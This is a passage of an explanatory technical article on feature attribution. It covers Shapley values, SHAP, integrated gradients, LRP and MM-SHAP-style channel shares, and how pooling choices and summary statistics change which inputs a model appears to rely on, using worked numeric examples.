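# Pooling per-input feature attributions to find which inputs a model relies on

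## What does an attribution score for a single input measure?

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Most explain one prediction at a time, but people who run models tend to want to know which inputs matter across many predictions. For example, a hospital might have a year's log of inputs and outputs from a model that predicts which patients will get worse. The model takes heart-rate readings, laboratory results and nurses' notes, and outputs a risk score. The staff want to know which of these sources contributes most to the scores. A common approach is to compute attribution scores for every logged input and pool them into one figure per source. The meaning of that figure depends on what the individual scores measure, which depends on choices usually left to the software's defaults.

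An *element* is the smallest part of an input that gets its own score, such as a token (a word or piece of a word), an image patch, or one sensor reading. A *channel* is a named group of elements from one source, such as all the tokens of the nurses' notes. An *attribution score* is a number for how much one element of one input contributed to one output of the model. It is positive if the element pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. The output has to be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the raw score of one class (its logit). The *attribution matrix* contains these scores, with one row per logged input and one column per element or channel. A channel's *pooled score* is a single number computed from its scores over all rows. Its *channel share* is the magnitude of that number divided by the total over all channels. The model's *profile* on a dataset is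 the list of pooled scores or shares for all channels.

An input element's contribution to an output can only be defined by comparison with a case where the element is missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to how people assign blame, which implicitly takes the absence of the cause as the baseline. Most models need a value for every element and cannot represent one as absent, so a *reference input* supplies a substitute, such as a black image, a mask token, a zero, an average, or values drawn from other data. Many methods then aim for completeness, the property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the real input x minus the output for the reference x′. The scores therefore divide up a difference between two outputs, and that difference depends on the choice of reference.

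### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to split the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution the players are the elements, and the proceeds v(S) are the model's output when only the elements in the set S are present. With d elements in all, forming the set N, element i gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

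The term in brackets is the change in output when element i joins the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the elements arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is an element's average effect on the output over all possible orders of arrival.

With two elements there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

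*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), either element alone gives an output of 0 and the two together give 1. Each element therefore contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second, so each scores the average, 1/2. If the reference is (1, 0), the first element already has its reference value, so adding it never changes the output, and the scores become 0 and 1. Both pairs of scores are correct for the same model and prediction, because each pair is relative to a different reference.

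Shapley values are appealing partly because they are provably the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable elements get equal scores, an element that never changes v gets zero, and the scores of a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the scores. Calculating them exactly requires v for all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 elements. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that use Shapley values as attribution scores and mostly approximate them. KernelSHAP, for instance, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. TreeSHAP, a later method in the family, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

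For linear models there is a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are independent, an element's score is its weight times the distance of its value from the mean. Take f = 3a + b, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a averages 2 and b averages 10 in the data. The average output is 16. One logged input has a = 4 and b = 7, so its output is 19. Here is the calculation for a:

- If a arrives first, the output goes from 16 to 3·4 + 10 = 22, a change of +6.
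- If a arrives after b, the output goes from 3·2 + 7 = 13 to 19, again +6.

The score of a is therefore 3(4 − 2) = 6, and the same steps give b a score of 7 − 10 = −3. The two scores sum to 3, which is the difference between 19 and 16.

In another logged input, a equals 2, and its score is zero although its weight in the model is still 3. A single score depends on both how strongly the model responds to an element and how unusual the element's value is in that input. This is the main reason one row of the attribution matrix is a poor guide to what the model relies on in general.

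The scores also depend on the reference. With zeros instead of the means, the scores for the first input would be 12 and 7, which add up to the whole output of 19. But zero is often an arbitrary point on a scale. If a were a temperature, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would move the zero and change the score, even if the model's weights were adjusted to keep every prediction the same. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes this objection to all-zero references, and shows that with a mean reference the scores no longer depend on how a variable such as gender is coded.

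### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Occlusion, the simplest method, covers part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. A weakness of covering one part at a time is that the scores can add up to more or less than the output. In the product model above, setting either element to zero at (1, 1) lowers the output by 1, so the two occlusion scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at the same input, both occlusion scores are zero because either element alone keeps the output at 1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places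 both methods in a family whose members differ in how they remove elements, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects. Occlusion and Shapley values can share the first two choices and differ only in the third.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, relies on slopes instead of removals. The gradient at the input, meaning how fast the output changes as an element changes slightly, looks like an obvious score but can be badly misleading. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to move in a straight line from the reference to the input, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance travelled:

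$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input are enough to approximate them. They can differ from Shapley values even when both use the same reference. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero reference, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

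### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) never runs the model on an altered input. It starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define the method by a conservation rule. If R is the relevance of a neuron, its portion of the output score, then the relevances in every layer must have the same total:

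$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{i} R_i^{(1)}$$

The basic way to pass relevance back through a network without changing the total is to split each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it. In an invented example, a network's output is 10, of which hidden neuron H supplied 6 and hidden neuron K supplied 4, so those are their relevances. Input element a supplied two thirds of what went into H and a quarter of what went into K, and element b supplied the rest. Then a receives 4 + 1 = 5 and b receives 2 + 3 = 5, which still add up to 10.

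Conservation alone does not determine what a score measures. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule for a linear classifier that conserves the total but gives every element the same sign as the output, so that nothing counts as evidence against a prediction. Working versions of LRP therefore add further rules, which people choose partly by how the heatmaps look. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, counted only positive contributions because heatmaps that included the negative ones did not look reasonable to them.

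LRP also has an implicit reference, which Lundberg and Lee, following earlier work, describe as a network whose activations are all zero. For f = 3a + b at a = 4 and b = 7, LRP's proportional rule gives a a score of 12 and b a score of 7, the same as the zero reference above. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different LRP scores, because the scores depend on how each network is structured. This makes the scores harder to compare across models.

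Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need extra rules for operations such as attention. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies such rules to score tokens in models that take both images and text, and *HiLRP* (2026) adds a safeguard to stop normalisation layers from silently erasing relevance deep in a vision model. But transformers also receive information about each token's position, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues prove in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that when this information enters at the input layer, relevance is not conserved unless position gets its own share.

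Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What stands in for an absent element

SHAP usually fills the empty slots with values from the data, and there are two ways to draw them. *Interventional* SHAP, also called marginal, draws the absent elements from the data regardless of what is present. *Observational* SHAP, also called conditional, draws them only from cases that match the elements that are present. In symbols, where X is a random input from the data and S̄ stands for the absent elements:

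$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose the hospital measures heart rate with two devices that nearly always agree. If the first reads 140 and the second is treated as absent, the interventional version may replace the second reading with 60 from another patient, while the observational version will use a value close to 140.

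Interventional and observational SHAP agree when the features are independent and can differ widely when they are not. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a clear example. The model is f = x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1/2 above its average. Interventional SHAP gives all of that to x₁. Observational SHAP gives 1/4 to each feature, because either value reveals the other. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the observational version confuses association with causation. To test whether the model relies on a feature, one changes that feature and leaves the others alone.

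Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. On loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, since interventional scores measure exactly the effect of such a reset. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover those genes from a trained model. Observational scores did better at this, because they gave some credit to informative genes even where the model used correlated genes instead.

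The interventional version seems right for the hospital's question, since the staff want to know about the model and not about physiology. But it requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as 140 and 60, and the model's behaviour on them can distort the scores.

Practice has moved the same way, though not everywhere. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally and used the interventional calculation as an approximation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says it is the default in recent TreeSHAP releases. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan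 and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning when so many variants are in use and give such different results. Because SHAP has more than one version, "we used SHAP" doesn't fully describe a method.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

Someone who asks whether a model relies on a channel may want to know whether the output changes when the channel's content changes, whether the channel makes the model more accurate, or whether the channel is statistically related to the target the model predicts. What follows is mainly about the change in output, and *reliance* means how much the output changes.

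The answers can easily differ for the same input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct for it. Age then affects the model's output and improves its accuracy, though it is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. The other two rows of the table are simple examples made up for contrast.

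| Channel | Does the output change with it? | Does it improve accuracy? | Is it related to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, as a correction for blood pressure | yes | yes | no |
| An exact copy of a useful sensor, with weight zero | no | no | yes |
| Random noise that got a non-zero weight in training | yes | no | no |

Haufe and colleagues criticise SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP for giving credit to suppressors. This is a failing for a scientist looking for causes of disease, but it is correct for the staff member with the log, because the model does respond to age. An input's contribution to accuracy has to be measured separately, for example with SAGE, which applies Shapley values to the model's error instead of its output.

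In their simplest example, the target is Y, the model computes x₁ + x₂, and in the data x₁ = Y − x₂, so the output is always exactly Y. If x₂ changed in the world, x₁ would shift by the same amount in the opposite direction and the output would stay the same. The model still relies on x₂, because "changes" here means editing x₂ alone in the log and rerunning the model, which moves the output one for one.

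## How do scores for tokens, pixels or sensor readings become a score for a channel?

The nurses' notes for one patient may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own attribution score. Scoring the notes as a single source means combining those scores into one. There are three common ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results even for a single input.

### Signed sums, absolute sums and whole channels

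A channel's score can be the sum of its inputs' scores, either with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose the notes consist of two tokens, a and b, and the model is f = a − b. If both tokens have the value 3 and the reference is zero, they score +3 and −3, so the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 6. Deleting both tokens leaves the output at 0, so the notes have no net effect. Deleting only a lowers the output by 3, so the model does respond to the notes. The signed sum measures the channel's net effect on this output, while the absolute sum also includes effects that cancel out inside the channel.

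The remaining way is to treat the whole channel as one player in the Shapley calculation, so that its elements are always present or absent together. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend this for models with many features, partly because it takes much less computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. With two channels, such as text and image, four runs of the model are enough: one with both channels, one with each alone, and one with neither.

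Jullum and colleagues prove that a one-player score equals the signed sum if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per channel, and the channels are statistically independent. Otherwise the two generally differ. Here is an invented model with two text tokens, a and b, and one image element, c:

$$f = 3a - 3b + 6abc$$

All three elements are 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, so the output is 6. The term 6abc is 0 until all three elements are present, so whichever element arrives last gets the whole 6. Each element is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 2 from this term. The scores are 5 for a, −1 for b and 2 for c. If the two text tokens must arrive together, there are only two orders, and text and image get 3 each.

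| Rule | Text | Image | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Absolute sum | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| One player per channel | 3 | 3 | 50% |

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) attributes the gap between summed scores and one-player scores to higher-order interactions between groups, such as 6abc here, and proposes using the size of the gap to measure how much of this interaction a model has learned. Some relatives of the Shapley value avoid the gap. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) gives the example of Owen values, which average only over orders in which the elements of each channel arrive consecutively. In the model above they are 4.5, −1.5 and 3, so the text tokens add up to 3, the same score text gets as a single player. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) gets a similar result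 by rescaling. It scores every token with another method, finds the image's share with a two-player Shapley calculation, and then multiplies the image scores by the factor that makes the totals match that share, which leaves the ranking within each channel unchanged.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores. That seems right for measuring a whole channel's net effect, but one-player scores also miss effects that cancel inside the channel, as 3a and −3b do above. With two channels, three of the four runs blank out at least one whole channel, so the scores depend heavily on how the model responds to that. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, ran this calculation on models that caption videos, using black frames and silence as the reference. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, blanking both channels raised the median raw score of the word being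 explained from 106.75 to 129.38. Going by those medians, the video and audio scores add up to a negative number, which probably reflects the model's reaction to black frames and silence more than its use of a normal clip.

Negative scores also make percentages awkward. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) treats video, audio and text as one player each and divides accuracy among them. For Gemini 2.0 on synthetic data, video gets 0.07, audio −0.24 and text 0.25. These add up to 0.08, so the text share would be over 300%. The benchmark leaves out percentages whenever a value is negative. Cascone and colleagues do report signed shares. In one of their models, the words already generated account for −26% of the output when the model names the source of a sound.

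Signed sums are most useful when the sign has a clear meaning. Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, study models that predict radio-link failures from several days of signal and weather readings. Their formula allows either signed or absolute sums over the time steps. They chose signed sums because they were explaining only correctly predicted failures, so a positive score always means that the input pushed the model towards predicting a failure that did happen. However, if a reading raises the predicted risk on Monday and lowers it on Tuesday, the two contributions can cancel out. Because they then remove features whose scores are near zero, they risk removing one that the model uses.

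### The MM-SHAP share

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, introduced a measure based on absolute sums that later work has often copied. It applies to models that take a text and an image. If φⱼ is the Shapley value of element j, and there are n_T text tokens and n_I image patches, then

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j=1}^{n_T} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j=1}^{n_I} |\phi_j|$$

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}, \qquad \text{V-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

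Suppose two text tokens score +3 and −3 and two image patches score +1 each. T-SHAP adds absolute values, so the text share is 6/8, or 75%. With signed sums it would be zero. Parcalabescu and Frank replace absent text tokens with a mask token and black out absent patches. Exact Shapley values would take too much computation, so they sample 2p + 1 subsets for an input with p elements, or about 80 for a typical caption.

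The purpose of taking absolute values is to detect whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. This also keeps every share between 0 and 100%, but random errors in the estimated scores no longer cancel, which inflates the sums.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, object that unsigned scores ignore direction. They want to catch models that answer from the question alone, for example by calling a banana yellow when the one in the picture is another colour. They give an element a positive score if it moves the prediction towards the answer the model would give without the image, then average the signed scores within each channel. They need the sign for this purpose, but it matters much less for measuring reliance, where the absolute sum seems a reasonable choice.

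Parcalabescu and Frank also cut the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens, which for most of their images means 16. They do this to keep the two channels balanced for captions of any length and images of any size. Otherwise, an image might have hundreds of patches while its caption has a dozen words, and the patches' many tiny scores could add up to more than a dozen large ones.

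### How finely to cut a channel

Matching the numbers removes one imbalance, but the caption's length then determines how the image is cut up, so the same photograph gets different patches with a longer caption. The cut can change the result even when the model and the input stay the same. In the invented model above, suppose the image consists of four patches and hiding any one of them makes the image useless. The last term now requires all six elements, and each gets 1 point from it. The text tokens score 4 and −2, and the patches score 1 each. The text share falls from 67% to 33% with signed sums and from 75% to 60% with absolute sums. With one player per channel, it stays at 50%.

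Another weakness of absolute sums is that dividing the input more finely can raise them but never lower them, as long as the scores of the pieces add up to the original score. For example, splitting a patch that scores 0 into halves that score +3 and −3 adds 6 to the image's total.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues repeated their calculation with three ways of grouping patches, which gave between 12 and about 71 image players. The inputs ranked in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991. This is reassuring for comparisons between inputs, but a finer grouping could still shift all the scores in the same direction. That would matter to someone who wants to know whether the image's share is 30% or 50%.

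Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to models that answer questions about music. They kept the rule that both channels have the same number of elements, so a ten-second clip with a 100-token question splits into windows of a tenth of a second. They warn that such windows may be too short to hold anything a listener would recognise. Removing a worked example from the prompt reduced the number of text tokens and so lengthened the windows. The audio share then fell from 0.50 to 0.47 in one model and from 0.23 to 0.21 in another. These changes are small, but removing the example changed both the text and the windows, and the two effects might have partly offset each other.

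Another option is to leave the numbers unequal and average over the elements instead of adding them up. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated both versions for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their elements are video frames and words, and their channels are the video, the question and the answer options. The first version divides each channel's absolute sum by the total. The second does the same with each channel's average magnitude per element. These are the video shares on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos:

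| Model | Frames | Video share from sums | Video share from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

VideoLLaMA3 ranks first among the models in reliance on video when scores are summed, but second to last when they are averaged. Cascone and colleagues found a similar reversal. Video contributed more than audio in all nine of their models, but when they divided each channel's contribution by the number of positions it occupies in the input, audio came out ahead in eight. They call the result support per position and say it does not measure a channel's importance.

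That seems the right way to read an average, which measures how much one frame matters relative to one word. Sampling the video twice as densely could roughly halve the video's average without changing what the model uses from the video. The sum is a better measure of reliance on a whole channel, ideally alongside a one-player score to check how dividing the channel into elements affects the result. When all channels have the same number of elements, which is the aim in MM-SHAP, sums and averages give identical shares.

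### Pooling over the words of an answer

A model that writes a sentence makes a separate prediction for each token, so each input element gets one score per output token. Researchers usually let the model write its answer from the full input, keep that answer fixed, and then score its tokens one by one.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to such models. They start by turning the scores for each output token t into ratios, because some tokens have much larger scores than others. They then average each input element's ratios over all m output tokens and take absolute values last:

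$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_j^t, \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{j=1}^{n_T} |\bar\phi_j|$$

The image total Φ_I is computed in the same way. The later audio versions are simpler because they use no intermediate ratios. Morais and Fuentes add up the absolute scores over all input elements and all output tokens, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) does the same for speech recognition from sound and lip movements.

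These rules can produce very different scores. The table shows two invented cases with one text element, one image element and two output tokens. "Absolute sum" is the rule from the audio papers.

| Scores for output token 1 | Scores for output token 2 | Text share, 2024 rule | Text share, absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| text 1, image 1 | text 1, image −1 | 100% | 50% |
| text 8, image 2 | text 0.1, image 0.4 | 50% | 77% |

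In the top row, the image makes one word more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. These effects cancel when the signed ratios are averaged, so the image appears to play no part. This seems to conflict with the reason for using absolute values, which was to count activity in either direction. Taking the absolute value of each ratio before averaging would solve the problem.

In the bottom row, the ratios give both output tokens equal weight, while the absolute sum lets the token with the larger scores dominate. Neither is clearly wrong. With equal weights, a comma counts as much as the word that answers the question. If absolute sums are used, the weights depend on which measure of the output the scores explain. Cappellazzo and colleagues explain the logarithm of each token's probability. If hiding the input makes one word a thousand times less likely and another only half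 as likely, the logarithm changes about ten times as much for the first word, so that word has far more influence on the share.

A single share for the whole answer can also hide changes as the model generates it. Cappellazzo and colleagues therefore divide the output into consecutive windows and calculate a share for each. These shares need careful interpretation because the words already written can carry information from the original input. After a captioning model writes "baby", it may predict the next word, "crying", partly from its own text and rely less on the sound. Cascone and colleagues treat the text generated so far as a separate channel. When they blanked out the video or the audio but kept the earlier words, the contribution of those words rose in every model.

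### From one input to many

Once each logged input has a total for each channel, there are two natural ways to compute a channel's share for the whole log. One averages the channel's share across inputs, and the other adds up the totals before taking the share. The results can differ widely. Suppose that in input A the text has a total of 9 and the image 1, and that in input B the text has 0.1 and the image 0.9. The text's share is 90% in A and 10% in B, so the mean share is 50%. Adding up the totals first gives the text 9.1 out of 11, or 83%.

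The share of the totals is itself an average of the per-input shares, but a weighted one. If input n has the text share sₙ and the total magnitude wₙ over all channels, then

$$\text{share of totals} = \frac{\sum_n w_n s_n}{\sum_n w_n} = \frac{10 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.83$$

MM-SHAP uses the mean of the shares, and so do Pollard and Wray. Cascone and colleagues divide summed contributions by summed outputs, which is a share of totals with the signs kept. If the hospital's staff want to know what the model typically relies on for a single patient, the mean share fits best because it counts each patient equally. It works less well for inputs like B, where nothing moved the output much and the share is a ratio of two small numbers. If they want to know which source accounts for most of the movement in the risk scores over the year, the share of the totals is a better fit, though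 a few patients with extreme scores can dominate it.

Parcalabescu and Frank justify averaging by citing additivity, the condition that a player's values for the parts of a game sum to its value for the whole. They mention the two halves of a football match. If a player's value φ is +3 goals in the first half and −3 in the second, additivity gives φ = 0 for the match. But MM-SHAP uses the absolute values |φ|, which are not additive. In this example they sum to 6 over the two halves, while |φ| for the whole match is 0.

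Dividing by each input's total also breaks additivity, even if every score is positive. For inputs A and B, the shares of 90% and 10% average to 50%, while adding the scores first gives a share of 83%. A mean of MM-SHAP shares is still a usable descriptive statistic, but it isn't the Shapley value of any combined game, so the theorem that makes Shapley values unique doesn't support it.

The argument does hold for signed scores when each channel is a single player. The average of a channel's signed scores over the log is exactly its Shapley value in a game whose payoff is the model's average output. However, a channel's effects on different inputs can cancel. For example, if the notes raise the risk score for half of the patients and lower it equally for the other half, their average score is zero.

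## Which summary statistic should be taken over the dataset?

Averaging a channel's signed scores is only one way to turn its column of the attribution matrix into a pooled score. Other common statistics can put the same channels in a different order. If φᵢ is a channel's score on input i and the log has N inputs, the main options are:

- The *signed mean* is the plain average, (1/N) Σ φᵢ.
- The *mean absolute value* drops the signs before averaging, (1/N) Σ |φᵢ|.
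- The *root mean square* is the square root of the average squared score, √((1/N) Σ φᵢ²).
- The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest.
- The *5th-to-95th percentile range* is the 95th-percentile score minus the 5th-percentile score, which leaves out the extremes.
- The *frequency among the top k* is the fraction of inputs on which the channel has one of the k largest absolute scores.

Suppose a robot's model takes in a camera image, a microphone signal and a battery reading, and outputs how cautiously the robot should move. These are invented scores for five inputs, all relative to the same fixed reference input:

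| Channel | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Microphone | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each of the three channels comes first on at least one statistic:

| Statistic | Camera | Microphone | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Root mean square | 1.79 | 1 | 2.68 |
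| Range | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Frequency in the top 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Frequency in the top 2 | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The signed mean measures how far a channel moves the average output from the reference output. If the scores satisfy completeness, the signed means add up to the total shift, which is 0 + 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 here. The battery accounts for more than half of this shift, through a single input. The camera's signed mean is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

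The mean absolute value measures how far a channel moves the output on an average input, in either direction. Of the six statistics, it comes closest to measuring reliance, and it ranks the camera first. It is also the usual default. The documentation for the *bar plot*, the standard chart in the SHAP software package, defines a feature's global importance this way. But the mean absolute value can't distinguish the battery's single score of 6 from five scores of 1.2. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) objects that a single number like this mixes up the size of an effect with how common it is, so a feature with a low pooled score can still be extremely important for a few people. It recommends plotting all the individual scores, which revealed rare but large effects on predicted mortality in its own data.

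The root mean square gives large scores more weight. The battery's score of 6 contributes 36 to the sum of squares, as much as nine scores of 2, so the battery overtakes the camera. This statistic suits someone who worries more about occasional large swings than frequent small ones.

The range is useful for finding unusual inputs, since a single extreme score can raise it. But it measures spread, not size, so the microphone gets zero although it raises every output by 1. The percentile range is less sensitive to outliers but needs far more than five inputs. If the battery scored 6 on 30 inputs in a log of 1,000 and 0 on the rest, its range would still be 6 but its percentile range would be 0. If it scored 6 on 100 of them, both would be 6.

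Frequency among the top k shows how often a channel is one of the main influences on a prediction, but ignores how large the scores are. With few channels, the choice of k matters a lot. The microphone, for example, is never the top channel but is always in the top two, so its frequency is 0% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 2.

### Why the signed mean of SHAP scores is zero

The robot's scores are relative to a fixed reference. SHAP instead usually fills in absent elements from a background dataset, and people often use the same log as both the background and the inputs to pool. The signed mean is then zero for every channel, however much the model relies on it.

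In observational SHAP, v(S) is an average over matching cases. Suppose the hospital groups its patients by heart rate and takes each group's average risk score. Weighted by group size, these averages give back the average risk for all patients. Grouping by heart rate and laboratory results together gives the same overall average. So adding the laboratory results changes v by zero on average, and the same is true for any channel j and any set S:

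$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0$$

A Shapley value is a weighted average of such differences, so its mean over the log is zero too. For example, in the earlier linear model f = 3a + b, the score of a is 3(a − 2), which averages 3(2 − 2) = 0.

Interventional SHAP needs a different argument, because mixing values from different patients can shift the average output. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that interventional scores are the average of the scores computed with each background case as the sole reference. Swapping the input and the reference reverses the sign of a score, so if every logged case serves in both roles, the scores cancel in pairs and average to zero. In the earlier product model f = x₁·x₂, each element scores +1/2 for the input (1, 1) against the reference (0, 0), and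 −1/2 when the two are swapped.

The signed mean can be informative if the pooled inputs are only part of the background data. If a averages 3 among patients on the night shift, their mean score for a is 3(3 − 2) = 3, which measures how they differ from patients overall. The signed mean can also be informative if each input's scores explain the class the model chose for that input, since a positive score then means the feature supported the model's prediction.

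A zero mean also affects the other statistics. The root mean square becomes the standard deviation of the scores, and a channel whose scores never vary must score zero every time. If the robot's model is a sum of separate functions, one per channel, using the log as the background subtracts each channel's mean from its scores. The microphone's scores all become 0, and the battery's become −1.2 four times and +4.8 once. The battery's mean absolute value rises from 1.2 to 1.92 and passes the camera's, which stays at 1.6. So even the ranking by mean absolute value depends on the reference. The ranges do not change, because subtracting the same number from all of a channel's scores keeps the gaps between them the same.

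Neither the signed mean nor the mean absolute value shows whether a higher value of a feature raises the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, rank features by mean absolute SHAP value and then fit a linear model to the original model's outputs, which gives each of the top features a signed coefficient. They prove that a feature that enters the model as a square can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value and a coefficient of exactly zero. Body temperature might behave like this in the hospital's model if fever and hypothermia both raise the risk. Kim and colleagues therefore also report how closely the linear fit reproduces the model's outputs. Their approach works for single numbers such as temperature, but not for nurses' notes, which have no higher or lower value.

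Averaging also loses information about direction on individual inputs. Using 100 sentences, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared two kinds of SHAP scores for a language model's internal features, those for the individual sentence and those averaged over many examples, to see which better matched the effect of switching a feature off. The sentence's own scores matched the direction of the effect better. They also matched its size better, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. This suggests that averages are a better guide to the size of effects than to their direction.

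### How much the choice matters in practice

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compares four of these statistics on two models, using SHAP scores. One model, trained on the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other, trained on the long-term health study NHANES, predicts a person's risk of dying relative to the typical risk. Age has the highest mean absolute SHAP score in both models.

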